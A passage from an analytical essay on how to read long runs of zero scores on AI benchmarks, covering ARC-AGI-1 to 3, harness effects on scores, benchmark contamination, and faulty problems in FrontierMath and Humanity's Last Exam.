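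ARC Prize's later paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, also presents reasoning models as a continuation of earlier work. It traces them to chain-of-thought prompting, which began as an external harness around GPT-3. By its account, OpenAI then developed the idea internally into a training method and eventually sold it as o1.

The claim is wrong if "architecture" means the design of the network, as it usually does in machine learning. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on the puzzles and their example pairs, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation tasks. The model can only do ARC puzzles, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose language models, but it shows that transformers can solve such puzzles.

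Models failed when they were asked for an immediate answer after their training had ended. Scores were much higher when researchers searched through GPT-4o's outputs, continued training a model during the test, or had a model write out long reasoning. The barrier was therefore specific to one way of using models, and it was not absolute, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 14% without any of these techniques.

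Whether progress jumped depends on which version of o3 is counted. The log-odds of success rose by 1.4 from GPT-4o to o1-preview. They rose by another 2.7 in three months from o1-preview to o3-preview with six samples, which does look like a jump. From o1-preview to the released o3 at medium effort, they rose by 1.6 in seven months. Earlier scores are too uninformative to settle this. If GPT-3's zero came from 100 tasks, the rule of three puts its success rate below about 3%, or log-odds of −3.5, but gives no lower limit, so base models may have improved a great deal between 2020 and 2024 or hardly at all.

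### ARC-AGI-2: a harder test of the same kind

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The new test kept the grids and the marking rule but had harder puzzles. Many have several steps, each using the result of the one before, or rules that apply differently depending on context. ARC Prize tried the tasks on more than 400 people, who took about 300 seconds per task, ten times as long as on ARC-AGI-1. The average participant scored 60%.

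In April 2025, o3 scored 1.9% at low effort and 2.9% at medium effort on the semi-private set, and the smaller o4-mini scored 1.6% and 2.3%. The set has 120 tasks, so these scores amount to between two and four tasks.

The same four configurations had scored between 21% and 53% on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize noted at the time that the older test was more sensitive, and its scores gave observers outside evidence that a run of zeros does not provide. The models' log-odds of success were 2.8 to 3.6 lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. If that gap had stayed at about 3.4, a model scoring 93% on ARC-AGI-1 would have scored about 30% on ARC-AGI-2. Models reached 93% on ARC-AGI-1 within a year, but by then they scored well above 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

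| When | System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 2.9% | $2.52 |
| By December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| By December 2025 | Poetiq's harness around Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.8% | not given |
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 61.4% | $0.04 |

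Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The simple forecast was right that the zeros would end, but scores rose much further than it predicted.

Vahdati and colleagues were more pessimistic. Every type of approach they surveyed did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and they took this as a sign of a fundamental limitation in combining rules. But a harder test lowers scores for any method, and ARC-AGI-2 took people longer too. They also argued that leading models were closing the gap only by spending far more per task. That was reasonable in early 2026, but ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* records 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 for two cents per task and 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for four cents.

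A more serious doubt is that models may have been trained on similar puzzles. ARC files store each colour as a number, and ARC Prize does not tell the model in its prompt which number means which colour. Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its chain of thought. ARC Prize concludes in *ARC-AGI-3* that ARC data was well represented in the model's training.

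ARC Prize believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on puzzles so varied and numerous that the models no longer needed to adapt much to a new one. It says this could happen if a model invents puzzles and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the model trains on the reasoning that worked. Repeating these steps could produce millions of examples. Keeping the test tasks secret does not prevent this kind of preparation if they closely resemble the public ones.

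The colour codes prove exposure to the format but don't show how many points that exposure added. If the effect was large, it could explain why scores rose faster than the log-odds forecast. It would also mean that the zeros ended partly because developers chose to work on this kind of puzzle. Such targeted work raises the hazard for a famous test and makes success on it weaker evidence about tasks that nobody has prepared for.

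Competition entries on ARC-AGI-2 lagged behind the commercial models and then overtook them. ARC Prize's rules require entries to be open source and run without internet access, so they cannot use a commercial model. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a winning score of 24% on the private set in November 2025, at $0.20 per task. Vahdati and colleagues note that the winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial training examples to reach that score.

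On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-2 did not require a language model either. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger (2026) solved 13.33% of its public evaluation tasks with a program search that uses no neural network and costs a small fraction of a cent per task.

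### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The games come with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and in the later ones the player has to combine what they learned in earlier ones.

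Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It also aimed for levels that random play would solve no more than once in 10,000 attempts, apart from some easy opening levels. At launch, the leading models scored as follows on the semi-private games:

- Claude Opus 4.6: 0.50%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.40%
- GPT-5.4: 0.20%
- Grok 4.20: 0.10%

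ARC Prize designs each new version around what current AI still lacks, so low scores at launch are partly by design. But the checks it describes for ARC-AGI-3 used people and random play, and did not remove individual games that a leading model could solve. The first scores were therefore not fixed in advance, unlike those on ZeroBench.

### How the scoring formula produces near-zero scores

The ARC-AGI-3 score measures efficiency as well as success. For each completed level, the evaluator divides the number of actions a typical successful person took by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25% for that level, and one that takes four times as many gets about 6%. Using fewer actions than the person earns only a small bonus. An uncompleted level scores zero, and the evaluator stops the model once it has taken five times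 as many actions as the person.

Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15 for the last. The game score cannot exceed the combined weight of the completed levels, and the final score is the average over all games. The formula produces the following scores for a five-level game:

| What the model does | Levels completed | Score |
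|---|---|---|
| Completes level 1 as efficiently as the person | 20% | 6.7% |
| Completes level 1 with four times as many actions | 20% | 0.4% |
| Completes levels 1 and 2 with twice as many actions | 40% | 5% |
| Completes every level with four times as many actions | 100% | 6.3% |
| Completes every level as efficiently as the person | 100% | 100% |

A model could therefore finish every game and still score 6%. People lose points too, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

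In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on the semi-private games. By itself, 0.43% could mean that GPT-5.5 completed the first level of every game slowly, or that it completed the first level efficiently in about one game in 15 and failed everything else.

The recordings help to choose between such explanations. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers used AI tools to review 160 recordings and reasoning traces from the public games, and checked the findings by hand. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but did not work out how that mattered to the game. In one game, Opus saw that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but never realised that it had to turn the container towards the target before pouring. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions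 on rules that did not apply.

Sometimes the models completed a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, and Opus never recovered, scoring 2.04% on the game.

So the models had some of the necessary skills, but the score barely reflected them. The near-zero scores seem to have come mostly from games the models never worked out, rather than from games they solved inefficiently. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to solve games but use far more actions than people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* instead reports that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

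### The dispute over the harness

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI was puzzled that a model able to solve open problems in mathematics did so badly at simple games, and found that ARC Prize's harness was part of the reason.

The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written with them, but without the reasoning it had to interpret the game from scratch each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early observations.

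OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and it had the model summarise old messages instead of deleting them, which is called *compaction*. Both are standard in OpenAI's own products, and it trains its models to work that way. With the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used one sixth as many output tokens.

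Headlines then compared this 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The two scores do not show which model was better, because OpenAI's comes from the public games and Anthropic's from the harder semi-private ones.

ARC Prize chose a common harness because it wants to measure how well a model handles something new, not how much work people have put into preparing it for one test. In an early trial, it hired researchers to build harnesses using only three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one built by a team at Duke. In another, it scored 0.0% with and without that harness.

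ARC Prize concluded in *ARC-AGI-3* that models could perceive the grids and use the controls, since one had almost completed a game through the same interface. It also concluded that a specialised harness could raise a model's score on one game by building in human insight about that game, without helping on the next. ARC Prize therefore gave every model the same short prompt and no tools.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate harness in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The model writes the rules of each game as a program, checks the program's predictions against what happens, and uses the program to plan its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's. This comparison somewhat overstates the harness's effect, because the team reran low-scoring games at a higher effort setting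 and kept the better result. ARC Prize's rules also exclude this sort of result, since the harness's designers could study the public games.

OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but approved general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparison harder, but thought this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and costs.

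By September 2026, ARC Prize was reporting two scores. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the difference on the semi-private games was large at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
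| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra seemed to need a lot of reasoning to do well. With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference, and the runs cost less. At maximum effort with the adapter, the model used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels.

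The harness also affects which model scores highest. In the December 2026 results that Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the standard harness, at 81.2%.

But the harness cannot fully explain the near-zero scores in spring. If OpenAI's settings had tripled GPT-5.5's score as they did GPT-5.6 Sol's, it would still have been only a little over 1%. The harness delayed and reduced the visible improvement, but better models largely overcame the handicap. The best semi-private score in ARC Prize's common harness rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in December.

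Small open models also made progress. In June 2026, Tufa Labs won the first interim prize with an entry in which a 27-billion-parameter model played by writing and running Python code (ARC Prize, 2026). The team found that hand-made tools hurt performance, while better base models helped. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition in December with a score of 72.56%.

### The three flat periods compared

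| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores while flat | 0% to 5% | Below 3% | Below 1% |
| Length | About four years, from 2020 | At most eight months, from March 2025 | About four months, from March 2026 |
| Main cause | Models answered at once, without search or reasoning | Same skills as ARC-AGI-1, but harder puzzles | Models did not work out the games, and the harness deleted their reasoning |
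| What ended it | Search, test-time training and reasoning models | Better reasoning models, probably helped by training on similar puzzles | Better models, then a harness that kept their reasoning |

The flat periods became much shorter, but three cases from one organisation are not enough to establish a trend. ARC Prize also chooses when to launch a new version and how hard to make it. The later tests came out when developers already had reasoning models and were improving them quickly, whereas in 2020 nobody had built one.

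During the flat period on ARC-AGI-1, an observer could have known that the puzzles were within reach of computers, because program search had solved about 20% of them in 2020. From 2022, there was also evidence that written reasoning could help large models on tasks where their scores had been flat. Neither fact showed when a language model would succeed. By September 2024 the signs were much stronger. GPT-4o scored 43% when it wrote thousands of programs, and accuracy was still rising with the number of attempts. These signs were not visible in its score for direct answers, which was 5%.

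Of the three tests, ARC-AGI-2 was the easiest to interpret. In April 2025, the models that scored below 3% on it were solving up to half of an easier test in the same format, and their scores on that test had risen quickly. It was reasonable to conclude that the new test was too hard to register their progress. An observer could not have known how much developers would train on similar puzzles, and so would probably have expected ARC-AGI-2 scores to rise more slowly than they did.

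The most useful clue about ARC-AGI-3 was in its launch paper, which reported that Claude Opus 4.6's score on one game rose from 0.0% to 97.1% with a different harness. An earlier preview with six other games had also produced a best AI score of 12.58%. By May, recordings showed models discovering parts of the rules and then losing track of them. These findings were good evidence against a barrier that no AI system could pass, and a reason to suspect the harness. But another game stayed at 0.0% with either harness, which was a reason not to blame the harness for every failure. The official scores also showed no sign of the coming rise. They fell from 0.50% for February's Opus 4.6 to 0.18% for its successor, Opus 4.7, two months before Opus 5 reached 30.2%.

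## Mathematics and coding problems that no model had solved

A test on which models score fairly well can still contain problems that every model fails, and the total score does not show each problem's run of zeros. FrontierMath, a set of several hundred mostly unpublished mathematics problems, has an unusually detailed record of such failures because Epoch AI has kept the results of many runs by many models.

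Mathematicians wrote the benchmark's problems. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 problems are research-level and can take an expert weeks. A model can run Python code while it works and must submit a short program that returns its answer. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are very rare. Even one correct answer in many attempts is therefore good evidence of some ability.

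### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) describes 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Pass@N | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 |
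| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 |

Earlier work on other benchmarks had suggested that pass@N rises by a constant amount each time the number of attempts doubles. At 5.4 points per doubling, GPT-5 would have solved every problem after roughly 9,000 runs. Instead, each doubling added about one point less than the last. If that pattern continues, going to 64 runs would add another half point and further runs would add nothing. Epoch AI therefore guessed that GPT-5's ceiling was below 50%, though it could not rule out very slow but unlimited growth.

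The curve's flattening shows that few problems were left that GPT-5 solves about once in 30 tries. It is much weaker evidence about problems that GPT-5 solves less often. Suppose GPT-5 solves each of 50 problems about once in 1,000 tries. It would solve only one or two of them in 32 runs, but about 32 of them in 1,000 runs, so the curve could flatten and then rise again.

The researcher randomly chose ten problems that no model had solved in any run and tested GPT-5 another 100 times on each to see whether it could occasionally solve them. All 1,000 attempts failed. By the rule of three, GPT-5's average success rate on these ten problems was probably below 0.3%.

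Epoch AI gives an example to show that this is still compatible with some ability. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps and GPT-5 gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It then gets all ten right with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1023/1024)ⁿ, so GPT-5 would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. GPT-5 had 132 attempts at each of the ten problems, and the chance that 132 attempts at a problem like this would all fail is 88%. Even if all ten problems were of this kind, there would be a 38% chance that all of the 1,000 extra attempts would fail.

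The same example shows why the limit of what one model can solve through repeated sampling poorly predicts what the next model can solve. If a new model gets each step right 80% of the time instead of 50%, it solves the problem in 11% of attempts, and 32 attempts would almost certainly include a success. This moderate improvement per step raises the chance of success more than hundreds of extra attempts by the old model would.

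### A ceiling for all the models of the day

Other models might have solved problems that GPT-5 could not, so Epoch AI pooled the 32 runs with 95 others, including 16 by OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, 20 by OpenAI's smaller o4-mini and one by Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Of the 290 problems, 165 (57%) had been solved by at least one model.

The models' successes overlapped heavily. Epoch AI sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 solved problems had solutions from at least two groups. GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one problem that nothing else had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, and it was the only system in the pool that could search the web. Some FrontierMath problems depend on adapting obscure results, so the obstacle in those was probably missing information rather than weak reasoning.

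Epoch AI then estimated how much of the benchmark the pool of models could solve with more attempts. Extrapolating the shrinking gains gave about one more percentage point for GPT-5 and six for ChatGPT Agent, and Epoch AI assumed another six for all the other models combined. Added to the existing 57%, these gains make 70%, on the generous assumption that none of them overlap. Epoch AI also allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, which left about 20% of the benchmark out of reach for the models of October 2025.

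Epoch AI admitted that its estimate for the other models was guesswork, but the 10% assumption turned out to matter most. That figure looked cautious because Epoch AI had estimated at FrontierMath's original release that 7% of problems contained errors, and in October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%.

### The repaired benchmark

On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human checks, Epoch AI released version 2. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1 to 3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4.

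Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for every model while the rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led in June, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists scores of 38% and 19% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the old version of FrontierMath.

The corrections undermine the reasoning behind the 70% ceiling, though the 87% result doesn't refute the ceiling itself, which was an estimate for older models on the uncorrected questions. Of the 300 original problems in Tiers 1 to 3, 172 (57%) needed no correction, and 57% is also the share that at least one model had solved by October 2025. The match may be a coincidence, since models can solve a problem that contains an error and fail a sound one. But it means that faulty questions could have accounted for nearly all of the failures that Epoch AI had attributed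 to difficulty.

In October 2025 Epoch AI planned to check whether later gains came from problems that some model had already solved, which would mean better reliability, or from problems that no model had solved, which would mean new ability. Gains could also come from repairs to the benchmark. The announcement of version 2 gives only total scores, but the published counts set some limits on how much each source contributed.

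Version 2 has 285 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and Claude Fable 5 solved about 248 of them. Models had solved 165 by October 2025, so at least 83 of the problems it solved were ones that no model had been known to solve by then. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems in these tiers, so the corrections could in principle explain all 83.

Repairs to faulty problems cannot explain all of the progress on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported in October 2025 that models had solved only nine of the 48 private problems. Claude Fable 5 solved about 36 of the 41 problems still in the benchmark in June, so at least 27 of these were newly solved. Epoch AI had repaired at most 14 Tier 4 problems, two in January and 12 in June. At least 13 of the newly solved problems had therefore been sound all along, and earlier models had either not been good enough to solve them or not had enough attempts.

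Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. OpenAI paid for the original benchmark and has the solutions to part of it, but Claude Fable 5 is Anthropic's model. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro also did no better on the problems OpenAI could see. Of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved at least once in two runs, five were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld from OpenAI, and three were among the 28 that OpenAI had.

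In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Less than a year earlier, no model had solved 39 of the 48 private problems. Models have since solved every problem that remained after the audit, so none of those problems marked a capability barrier.

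### Why faulty questions collect among the unsolved ones

A model can match a wrong answer key only by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it. As models improve, they solve more of the sound problems, so faulty ones make up a growing share of those left unsolved. If ten problems on a 100-problem test are faulty and no model ever gets credit on them, only those ten will remain once models have solved the other 90.

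| Share of sound problems solved by some model | Sound problems left | Faulty problems left | Chance that an unsolved problem is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81 | 10 | 11% |
| 50% | 45 | 10 | 18% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| 99% | 0.9 | 10 | 92% |

The prior odds that any given problem is faulty are 1 to 9. Every model fails a faulty problem. Once models have solved 90% of the sound problems, a sound problem has only a 10% chance of being unsolved, so the Bayes factor is 10 and the odds that an unsolved problem is faulty rise to 10 to 9. Universal failure is little evidence of a faulty problem when models are weak, but when they are strong it is a reason to check the answer key before concluding anything about the models.

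Faulty problems may also explain part of the October 2025 study's result, in which no model had solved 43% of the problems. If 10% of all the problems were faulty and no model got credit for any of them, they made up a little under a quarter of the unsolved ones. At the audit's figure of 42%, they could have made up almost all of them.

Like the unsolvable river crossings, a faulty question defeats every system, so it has no bearing on whether AI can do mathematics.

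Some faults in problems can be detected from models' answers. One of FrontierMath's public sample problems had an error in its statement, and several models had been giving 281718171540, the right answer to the problem as written. Models rarely agree on an integer that large by chance. They may share a mistake, since their errors are correlated, but the official answer is worth rechecking when several models agree on a different one.

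The two Tier 4 repairs of January 2026 show how such faults affect a record. In one case the automatic grader was at fault, and when Epoch AI regraded the old answers, it found that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved the problem. In the other case the question was wrong, so Epoch AI ran the corrected version on every model that had scored above 10% on Tier 4. Two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it and the rest failed.

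In a results table, a technical failure can look the same as a failure to solve the problem. When Epoch AI tested xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the model scored 2%, but eight of its 48 attempts hit connection errors, which usually counted as wrong answers.

The screening process for Humanity's Last Exam, the 2,500-question academic test, also favored faulty questions. The test's makers sent draft questions to human reviewers only if leading models failed them, and a question with an incorrect answer key almost always passes that filter. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 logged attempts passed. If 5% of the 70,000 had been faulty and all of those had passed, they would have made up 27% of the 13,000. Reviewers then had to find the faulty questions, often in fields that few people know well.

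In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the released version of Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question and its official answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and an internal team of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions without changes. Another 1,143 had faults that experts could repair without changing what the question was meant to test. The other 689 remained uncertain, for example because specialists disagreed or because an answer depended on an unstated convention.

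Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. On items where the original question or answer was wrong, their scores rose by 30 to 40 points. These figures are consistent if roughly a quarter of the items had such an error and scores on the others barely changed.

This method risks circularity because strong disagreement between the models and the official answer was one of the signals that an item needed attention. A wrong official answer that matched the models' answers would have been less likely to be flagged, and repairs could drift towards the models' existing answers. Partly for this reason, Zhai and colleagues, who work at the language model developer Alibaba, left the final decisions to people. Even so, the size of the gain on faulty items is probably an upper estimate.

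In coding benchmarks, the faults are more often in the hidden tests than in an answer key. OpenAI audited only the SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 struggled with, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That percentage is a poor estimate for the whole benchmark, but it shows that problems models persistently failed were more often than not seriously flawed.

### Problems that nobody had solved

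Some newer tests consist of problems with no known solution. Scores on these tests start at zero regardless of what models can do, so repeated zeros begin to count as evidence of a barrier only after capable systems have seriously attempted the problems.

In January 2026, Epoch AI released a pilot version of the benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems, with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A computer program can check a proposed solution to each. One problem was to find a polynomial of degree 23 with the symmetry group M₂₃. Mathematicians could check a candidate quickly but had no method for finding a polynomial that worked.

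Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* reports that in the first trials, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers but failed on the open problems. They either tried numerical search where a new idea was probably necessary, or recognised the problem as unsolved and gave up. When a model gives up, the trial hardly tests its ability.

In March 2026, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of the problems, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson had published in 2019 and had since tried several times to prove without success. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and another version of GPT-5.4 could then solve it at least some of the time in Epoch AI's harness. Models from three companies solved the problem at nearly the same time, which fits general improvement better than a special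 trick by one developer. The results in Epoch AI's harness also show that Barreto and Price's prompting was not essential.

The record since then is harder to read, because Epoch AI has changed the list of problems as well as testing models on it. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes these changes:

- In March 2026 it removed a problem with an AI-generated solution, after deciding that no solution would be publishable in its own right.
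- In July it expanded the list to 50 problems and dropped two because the checking programs might reject correct solutions.
- Also in July, it removed the problem that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved, a Ramsey-style question about hypergraphs, because in hindsight it was not notable enough.
- In September it removed a problem because any counterexample might be too large for the checking program.

Each decision is defensible, and the pages for solved problems are a public record. But dropping a problem as too minor after a model has solved it makes AI's record look worse than it was. Counting only the solved problems still on the list would miss the two that Epoch AI withdrew.

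Credit for some solutions is also unclear. In August 2026 a group of mathematicians found a polynomial for M₂₃ with AI help, and one of them said it would probably be impossible to separate the human and AI contributions sharply. Epoch AI first classed this as a human solution. In September it added a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and reclassified several problems under it. It had also provisionally credited AI with constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 1s and −1s whose rows are mutually perpendicular, though a team of three people and Claude had found it. Whether such cases end a run of AI failures depends on whether "AI" means a model working alone.

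Some of the problems are probably impossible. A program can check an object that a model has constructed, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution in the required form, or 5 to 20 problems in a list of 50. As models solve the others, the impossible ones will make up a growing share of those left. The mathematician Daniel Litt, who helped select the problems, expects some early solutions and then a lull, and remarks in the same document that nobody will ever know when the benchmark is saturated.

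### FrontierMath Erdős

The format of FrontierMath Erdős avoids most of these difficulties. Its problems come from the hundreds posed by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who maintains a website that catalogues them, chose the 68 he considered most interesting and difficult among those still open in August 2026. The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A false conjecture is therefore still a fair problem, and the only impossible ones would be those that Lean's axioms neither prove nor refute.

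Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results, from September 1. Five models had one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 all scored zero.

The four zeros depended partly on the budget. According to a footnote in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Epoch AI had not known GPT-6 Astra's real price and had let it spend almost twice the intended amount. With this larger budget, the model also disproved problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, at a cost of $405. Epoch AI did not count this result, but the official score would have been three if the limit had been $500.

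The zero scores also depended on the requirement to write the proof in Lean. An earlier OpenAI proof about another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the prose version could cite. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of solving an open problem averaged about $110 across nine AI solutions, excluding a few exceptionally expensive ones, while putting a solution into Lean averaged about $940 across 49. Binder calls the estimates highly uncertain, and the two averages come from different sets of problems. If they are even roughly right, a model with $300 could often afford to find a proof but not to formalise it, so it would score zero even if it found one.

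Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varying the harness. Counting these and the official run, the model solved five problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
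| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

GPT-6 Astra made between two and five attempts at each of another 56 problems, 172 attempts in total, and solved none of them. This is good evidence that few of them were like problem 548. If the model solves a problem one time in three, it has about a 30% chance of failing three attempts in a row, so one such problem could easily be among the 56. If there were three, the chance that the model would fail every attempt at all of them would be under 3%. But we cannot tell from these failures whether the model would solve a problem once in 100 attempts or never. Testing that would be expensive at several hundred dollars per attempt, and all the attempts together had already cost over $220,000.

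On October 6, five weeks after the launch, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced hundreds of new results from an unreleased model, including solutions to many of the 68 problems. The model used the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result. By October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the number of problems solved by anyone had reached 17, including the five solved by GPT-6 Astra.

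Another 12 problems were solved within two months. At most seven of them were outside the group of 56, so GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve at least five of them in two to five attempts each. None of the models Epoch AI had tested could have memorised a solution, because their training data ended in June 2026 or earlier.

The October results came from a newer model, and OpenAI did not require it to finish a Lean proof for $300, so the effects of ability and test conditions cannot be separated. Either explanation is evidence against a barrier on those 12 problems. Better systems than the four that scored zero in September have now failed on the 51 that remain unsolved, so the zeros on those problems are somewhat stronger evidence of a barrier than they were then.

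OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which companies announcing AI proofs have often left out. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, a success rate of about 9%. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The roughly 3,600 failures are a far larger set of zeros than any benchmark contains. We can conclude little from them without knowing how long the model worked on each one, and the reported average of three hours covers only the successes.

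Testing AI on problems with unpublished human solutions ensures that every question has an answer. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten such problems in October, each with a solution of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own and nine when directed by an academic team's harness, and every problem was solved by at least one system. In the same week, the entrant built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, made major errors on all ten and so scored zero. The reviewers judged Kimi K3 generally weaker than the best model of ten months earlier.

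## Zero scores on dangerous tasks

A developer may release a model because it scored zero on a test of hacking or hazardous biology, so misreading that score can do more harm than misreading a zero on a mathematics test.

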